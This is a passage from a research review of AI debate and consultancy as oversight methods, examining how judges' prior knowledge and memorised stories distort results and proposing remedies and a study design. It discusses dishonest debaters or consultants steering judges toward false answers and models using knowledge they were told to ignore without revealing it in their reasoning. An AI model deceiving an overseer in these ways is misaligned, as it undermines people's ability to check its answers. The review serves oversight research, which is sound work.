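Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person a single session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics in science and technology that they expected few people to know well, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Some of the topics are better known, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes.

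Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one. Participants said how confident they were, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered the specific question again. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert in both the debates and the consultations.

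The study kept 507 responses from about 690 people across five experiments. Roughly half came from judges who held the true general belief and half from judges who held the false one. When the groups were too unequal in size, a script randomly removed responses from the larger one. The main debate experiment had 92 judges, and the consultancy experiment had 80.

| General belief at the start | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
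|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The judges who scored 20% from the question alone did far worse than blind guessing because a false belief led them to the wrong option. Averaging their scores with those of better-informed judges gives a result near 50%, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a group with no relevant beliefs.

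The overall gain after debate was significant (*p* = .028), and consultancy produced no gain. Random changes of mind could explain some of the gain after debate, but not all of it. The debate group started unusually low, below chance, so random switching would have moved its accuracy towards 50%. But 19 judges switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, while random switching would have given about 13 and 10.

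In two other experiments in the study, judges went through the same steps and then discussed the question in a group. Combining their answers from before the discussion with those from the main experiment gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points in the main experiment, because it comes from a larger sample.

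The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. A significant gain in one group but not in the other does not show that the two groups differ. The final scores differ by nine points with a standard error of nearly eight, so they are compatible with no difference. The before-to-after changes differ by 19 points with a standard error of about nine, which is just enough to suggest a real difference before correcting for the number of comparisons. But consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, while after debates it rose from 58 to 68.

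In a further experiment, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question. The score was not significantly above chance, but if people do carry over what they learn, a judge who sees two debates on one topic already has some knowledge of it in the second.

Carro and colleagues also combined judges into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups in which most members began with the true belief reached 86.1%, but those in which most began with a false belief reached only 44.4%, so adding judges helps less when they share the same mistake.

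### Model judges on the same questions

The model judges had much more prior knowledge of these topics. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both began near 85%. GPT-5.2 improved after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. After a consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 fell by nearly eight points, and the drop was significant.

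Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helped people but had mixed results for weaker models. Part of that contrast may come from the judges' initial accuracy. The 324 human judges gave up 16% of their correct first answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which started with many more correct answers, gave up only 10% of them and corrected 18% of its wrong ones. If a judge started at 85% accuracy and changed its answers at the human rates, debate would lower its accuracy by about eight points.

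This calculation is rough because the questions that a strong judge gets wrong may be harder to correct, and because many of the correct human answers were guesses. A well-informed judge can still improve. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and abandoned only two of its 168 correct ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. It did this for the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study, which could not see the story.

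Three small open models did worse after debates, though only Gemma-3-4B declined significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of Gemma's decline came from the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. A preference for the first argument is unrelated to the model's prior knowledge.

Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after debate, whereas people with real false beliefs improved. But the researchers told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would treat its own mistake.

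### Asking for an answer before the debate

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked judges for an answer before the session, while Khan and colleagues ran a separate baseline instead. Asking first let them see which judges changed their minds and in which direction. The 39.5% figure for mainstream judges and the comparison of human and model judges above both depend on these initial answers.

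Using each judge as their own comparison also requires fewer people. With this design, the 16-point change in the main debate experiment by Carro and colleagues has a standard error of about five points. A study that gave one group only the question and another group the debate would need about 200 people in each group to be as precise.

The main drawback of asking judges for a first answer is that they may be reluctant to abandon it. This would make debate look less effective at correcting mistakes, but also less likely to mislead judges who began with the right answer. A quarter of judges in the main debate experiment did change their answers, as did over 40% in consultancy, but these rates might have been higher if nobody had asked for a first answer. None of these studies compares judges who gave a first answer with judges who did not.

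Asking twice could also have the opposite effect if people take the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Asking about the general belief first, as Carro and colleagues did, may prompt people to give a specific answer consistent with it, which could explain some of the gap between the two belief groups at the start.

Another risk is that the experts learn what the judge thinks. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' first answers from the debaters, but Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's starting probabilities, which a dishonest debater could use to decide which hunch to encourage. However, a probability near 50% is a weaker commitment than a choice between two answers, so the judges in Michael and colleagues' study may have felt freer to change their minds.

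A direct test of commitment would ask a random half of the judges for a first answer and send the other half straight to the debate. Everyone would answer at the end, and any difference between the halves would come from having asked for a first answer. Such a test would be difficult to run because detecting a five-point effect would take roughly 1,500 judges in each half. Commitment is easy to avoid when the judge is a model that researchers only prompt. They can ask it the question alone in one session and present the debate in another, so the first answer can't influence the second.

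## Ways to remove or correct for what the judge knows

The simplest remedy is to ask a model judge every question without a transcript and drop the ones it gets right before running any debates. This takes little compute, but it removes questions the judge guessed correctly along with those it knew. How much harm this does depends on whether the judge guesses the same way each time.

### Dropping the questions a judge can answer

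Suppose there are 1,000 questions with two options each. The judge knows 200 of the answers and guesses the other 800, getting half of them right. Suppose also that it makes the same guess each time it sees a question. Dropping every question it gets right without a debate then removes the 200 it knows and 400 lucky guesses. It will always get the remaining 400 wrong, so its baseline is 0%. A debate cannot lower its score, and one that merely confused the judge into choosing at random would appear to add 50 percentage points.

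Now suppose that each guess is an independent coin toss, and that the researcher asks every question in both answer orders and drops only those the judge gets right twice. This removes the 200 questions the judge knows and about 200 of the 800 it guesses on. On a retest, the judge will score near 50% on the other 600, as it should. With four runs instead of two, only about 50 questions would be dropped because of lucky guesses, but extra runs don't help if the judge makes the same guess on a question every time.

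Real judges are somewhere between these cases. A safer rule is to drop every question on which the judge picks the same option in both orders, whether right or wrong. If the judge's guesses are independent, this leaves about 400 questions, without favoring the ones that mislead the judge. No questions remain if the guesses are fixed, so the researcher needs another remedy.

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, using online plot summaries and passages from the books. They then asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer without the book, and dropped every question that any of the four got right. This test, together with checks for accuracy and realism, reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124, and the test accounted for most of the reduction. A debate study that lost the same share of 400 questions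 would keep about 39.

When Du and colleagues retested models without the books, accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 11.7%. The questions ask for a name, a number or a short phrase, so blind guessing should score close to zero. The models used as filters scored between 4.0% and 10.4%, although they would have scored zero if they gave the same answers every time. On average, they did no worse than the models not used in the filter. This suggests that a filter built on four strong models also works fairly well for other models, at least for novels with their own encyclopedia pages.

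*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that must remember long documents, used a milder rule. Three models attempted 1,604 questions without the documents, and the researchers dropped a question only if at least two of the three answered correctly. This removed 190 questions (11.8%). The models could also abstain, which matters a great deal when questions have two options, because if all three had to guess at random, at least two would be right half the time, and the rule would discard half of the questions that none of them knew.

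A filter built on one judge may not reduce the share of answers another judge knows. Suppose a new judge also knows 200 of the original 1,000 answers, but its knowledge is unrelated to the old judge's. About 120 of those questions will be among the 600 that survived the two-order filter, so the new judge still knows a fifth of the set. If both judges know the same 200, the filter removes them all. Models may also share hunches, in which case a filter that leaves one judge below 50% will also leave the other below 50%. Khan and colleagues filtered their questions by human readers' performance, so their filter was not designed to remove what a model knows.

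Dropping whole stories avoids most of these problems. On a story with 17 questions, about the average for QuALITY, a judge that guesses independently between two options will get 14 or more right less than 1% of the time. A judge that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will do so about 92% of the time. A researcher who drops stories at that threshold will therefore drop very few because of lucky guesses, and won't be keeping questions because the judge guessed them wrong. The rule will miss a judge that knows only how the story ends. Like any filter based on bare questions, it will also miss a judge that remembers the story only when the debaters start quoting it.

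### Stories the judge cannot have read

A judge model cannot have trained on a story published after its training data ends. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how well models imitate an author's style and thinking, used five novels from late 2024 and 2025 for this reason. All were by well-known writers, including Stephen King and Suzanne Collins. Such books suit a debate study less well because human judges may have read them, a new book in a series shares characters with the old ones, and copyright makes it hard to publish the texts with the transcripts.

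Newer models also reduce the number of stories a study can use, because their training data is more recent. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for tests of forecasting, where a model should not know how an event turned out. The most capable models tend to have the latest training data, and a comparison of several models can use only events that happened after all of their training cutoffs. Likewise, a debate study with four judges needs stories newer than the latest of the four cutoffs, and may need new stories if it adds a fifth judge.

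A publication date can mislead, so it also helps to test whether models remember the text. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, ran five probes on each story with each of six models. Each model took a name-cloze test and a continuation test, tried to identify the work from its first 300 words, predicted the ending from a synopsis of the setup, and was asked whether it knew the story, given its title, author and place of publication. The researchers kept a story only if no probe showed memory of the text. They reviewed every apparent sign of memory by hand and found another cause for each, such as easily guessed names or scene headings that scripts repeat. They replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names.

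They also kept scripts whose endings follow genre conventions, since a model can predict such an ending without remembering the script. A debate study would need to be stricter, because a predictable ending lets the judge answer questions unaided, so even a new story needs a closed-book score. Du and colleagues report closed-book scores, but many of their novels are old. A collection of long fiction that postdates current models and comes with closed-book scores is hard to find.

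Researchers could instead pay people to write stories. At ten cents a word, 80 stories of 5,000 words each would cost $40,000, not including the questions. Five questions per story would make a test set of 400. The stories prevent a judge from answering from memory only while they stay private. If researchers published them with the answers, later judges could be trained on them, and a researcher who sends them to a commercial model has to make sure the provider will not train on them.

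Generated stories are much cheaper, but a judge from the same family as the model that wrote them may find the plots easy to predict. To prevent this, the researcher can write the question and both options first, toss a coin to decide which option will be true, and only then have the model write the story. No judge can then be expected to score above 50% from the question alone. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen their COVID-19 claims for stylistic tells and for implausible wrong versions. With a coin toss, a tell points to the wrong option as often as the right one, so it cannot raise the average score. The wrong option must still be plausible enough to argue for, and a generated story may contain too few details for a dishonest debater to quote.

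### Changing the names

A researcher who wants to keep using QuALITY can alter its stories. The easiest change is to rename the characters so that their names no longer remind the judge of the original. The names have to be changed in the story, question and options before the debaters see them, and the quotation checker has to use the renamed text. *Beyond Math* (2024), which tests whether models can reason about stories without relying on recall, describes three kinds of replacement: placeholders such as P0 and P1, names from another culture, and other names from the same culture. Placeholders give the judge the least to recognise, but probably make a debate harder to follow.

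Some replacement names could lead the judge to recall a different text. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT, when they filled in a masked name wrongly, were more likely to choose a character from a book they had memorised than from one they had not. Names strongly associated with famous novels are therefore poor replacements.

Renaming takes care. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models notice insults disguised as politeness, replaced names, aliases and titles containing names in 525 questions about fictional scenes. A program checked that every replacement was reversible, and two models checked that the meaning was preserved. The researchers dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or that they could not repair. On the remaining 508, four models' scores fell by between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points, averaged over two sets of new names, while the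 score of a model trained for the task did not fall. *STAGE* (2026) renamed the characters in 151 screenplays and asked 5,010 questions, with retrieved scenes and with the question alone. Accuracy was slightly lower with the new names in all four comparisons, but the interval for every difference included zero.

Renaming can lower a model's accuracy even when the model isn't relying on memory. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, found that three kinds of model did worse on five datasets when a program changed the names, although the models could read the passage. *ALIAS* (2026), which tests models on formal specifications of software, found that renaming lowered one model's score by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen. A debate study could allow for this effect by also renaming the characters in new stories. Only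 the extra fall in accuracy on the old stories would then suggest memory.

Renaming may also leave much of a memory intact. In the *ALIAS* experiments, training on a specification made models assign it a higher probability, and renaming removed only about half of that increase. A judge could likewise recognise a story from its plot after the names are changed.

### Changing the plot

Researchers can run a more revealing test by changing a fact in the story so that the distractor becomes the right answer and the original answer becomes wrong, then running the debate again. The judge can now get the question right by following the transcript, but not by following its memory of the published story.

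Suppose a judge with no memory of the stories would be right 76% of the time with either version, but the actual judge answers from memory on a fifth of the questions. It will score 80.8% with the original stories and 60.8% with the altered ones. The 20-point difference is the share of questions the judge answered from memory. Unlike a question-only baseline, this comparison also detects memories that the debaters' quotations trigger.

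*COFFEQA* (2026), a method for training question-answering models, includes a prompt for this kind of edit, in which a model changes a passage as little as possible so that it clearly supports a different answer. This is easiest when the passage is short and the answer is a name or date. A character's motive may come up in a dozen places in a 7,000-token story, and if the edit misses one, the dishonest debater can quote it and the quote will pass the checker. Someone therefore has to read each altered story in full and confirm that the new answer is right. The new plot may also be less natural than the old one, which would lower accuracy even for a judge with no memory of the original. People who have never read the story can serve as a control, because any difference in their scores between the two versions comes from the edit.

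### When memory and text conflict

Several experiments have tested whether a model follows a text it was told to follow when that text conflicts with its memory. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade short answers by comparing them with a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. A grader that followed its instructions would accept answers that matched the false reference and reject all others.

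GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when it was given a false reference answer chosen at random from answers of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false reference was plausible. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the random references. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the grader's own mistaken belief, so the conflict between the reference and the grader's belief caused it. The problem was worse when the false reference named a famous person. Detailed instructions, solved examples and reasoning before answering did not resolve it.

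Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a model's beliefs affect how it answers from a passage, and that a passage affects how it answers from memory. For each model, they collected beliefs that it expressed consistently, then wrote passages that agreed with or contradicted them. When they told models to answer only from the passage, every model did better if the passage agreed with its belief. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points higher with agreeing passages than with implausible contradictions. When they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. A plausible text can therefore lead a model to answer against what it knows, and a dishonest consultant might do the same.

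Neither experiment was a debate, and debate experiments that alter the source story in this way are hard to find. The results may not transfer directly, because in both experiments the model saw a text that contradicted its memory and nobody defended the remembered answer. In a debate about an altered story, the dishonest expert would argue for that answer, which could make memory harder to override than in these experiments. In consultancy, the judge would hear that argument only when the consultant was dishonest.

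### Using a weaker judge

A smaller or older judge will usually remember less, but it may also be worse at weighing arguments. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, and that trivial features of an argument misled weaker judges more easily. They advised using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found signs that better models make better judges, but cautioned that earlier studies had tried only a few models.

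A weaker judge does not necessarily follow the transcript more faithfully. GPT-5 presumably knows more science than GPT-4o, yet it followed the false references far more reliably. An older judge is most useful when the stories are newer than its training data, because it cannot have seen them in training. Because it is weaker, it would be a poor guide to how a current model would judge, but it could still show whether debate beats consultancy when neither can benefit from the judge's memory.

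### Telling the judge to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to disregard prior knowledge is easy, and Li and colleagues tested whether it works. They gave nine models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and others after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well.

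The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap, measured by the squared error of the stated probabilities. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections receive so much more coverage. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps, but 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so a reader could not have detected the leak from it.

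The later events might simply have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell within one model's training period and after the other's. The model whose training data could have included the outcomes had an error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for the other, although the two had similar errors on events after both training periods.

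Lee, Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between what models report and what they do in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026). They told models to play a person who had never heard of an obscure product or organisation. Two models denied knowing it in answer to all 96 questions put to each. Yet five models, from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash families, rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The names were imperfectly matched, which might explain some of the difference. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that, in most of their replies, open-weight models playing a character used information the character could not have heard or understood, although most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived.

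In a debate study, the instruction could do more harm than good. A judge might follow it when it sees only the question, where relying on memory is obvious, but still use its memory when reading a transcript. In the earlier example, memory raised the question-only score from 48% to 58.4% and the debate score from 76% to 80.8%. If the instruction returned only the question-only score to 48%, the study would measure a gain from debate of 32.8 points, when the true gain is 28. Without the instruction, it would measure 22.4.

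### Correcting the analysis

A researcher who cannot change the stories or the judge can report results separately for questions the judge answers correctly and incorrectly on its own. This shows whether debate corrects mistakes or only preserves what the judge already knew. But the split introduces regression to the mean. Luck accounts for some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so accuracy in both groups will move towards the average on any second test.

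The table uses the earlier example of a judge that knows 200 of 1,000 answers and guesses the rest independently. The assumed accuracy with debate is 76% on the questions the judge does not know.

| | First unaided answer | Second unaided answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the first time (600 questions) | 100% | 66.7% | 84% |
| Wrong the first time (400 questions) | 0% | 50% | 76% |
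| All questions | 60% | 60% | 80.8% |

Compared with the first answers, debate seems to correct 76% of the judge's mistakes and turn 16% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Compared with the second answers, it raises accuracy by 26 points in one group and about 17 in the other. The researcher should therefore use one unaided run to form the groups and a separate one as the baseline. This does not work with people, because they remember their first answer. A study of human judges could instead include a control group that answers twice with no debate in between.

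Splitting the questions can also leave one group very small. In Carro and colleagues' study, model judges given no instruction about what to believe answered 79.58% of the questions correctly before the debate. Such a judge would get only about 20 of 100 questions wrong, leaving few on which to test whether debate can correct it.

Another correction is to subtract the judge's unaided accuracy on each question from its accuracy on the same question after the debate. Averaged over all the questions, this gain is free of regression to the mean, because lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out. Selecting only the questions with the lowest baselines would reintroduce regression to the mean. The average gain, like any difference between two scores, still shrinks when the judge already knows some of the answers. In the table, it is 20.8 points instead of 26.

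All these corrections need a separate baseline for every judge, like those Kenton and colleagues ran for each of their four models. Human baselines also need to present the answers in both orders, because Khan and colleagues found that people's preference for one position was noticeably stronger when they saw only the question.

### A design for a new study

The remedies that work best together are new stories, coin tosses and altered plots. New stories make it unnecessary to filter by the judge's answers, and the researcher can use a strong judge without asking it to forget anything. Including some QuALITY stories would show how much memory had mattered in the older studies. A study could proceed as follows:

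1. Write 400 questions for about 100 new stories, with two plausible options each. Toss a coin to decide which option is true, then have people or a model write the stories accordingly. Keep everything private until the study is over.
2. Have people read each story in full and answer its questions. Repair or drop any question whose answer they find unclear.
3. Add 400 questions about QuALITY stories. Prepare each story in its original form and in a version that makes the distractor true, and check both versions in the same way.
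4. Ask every judge model each question without a transcript, in both answer orders and in at least two separate runs. On the new stories, a score clearly different from 50% points to a mistake in the coin tosses or a leak.
5. Run debates and consultancies on all the stories, and check quotations against the version the experts read. Show each human judge only one version of a story and one question about it.
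6. Use the new stories to compare debate with consultancy and with the unaided score. Use the difference between the two versions of the QuALITY stories to estimate how often memory decided the verdict, after subtracting the difference for people who do not know them. With 400 questions, the raw difference for a model judge has a standard error of about three points, so the study could detect memory that decided more than about 6% of the verdicts, or somewhat more once the human scores add their own error.
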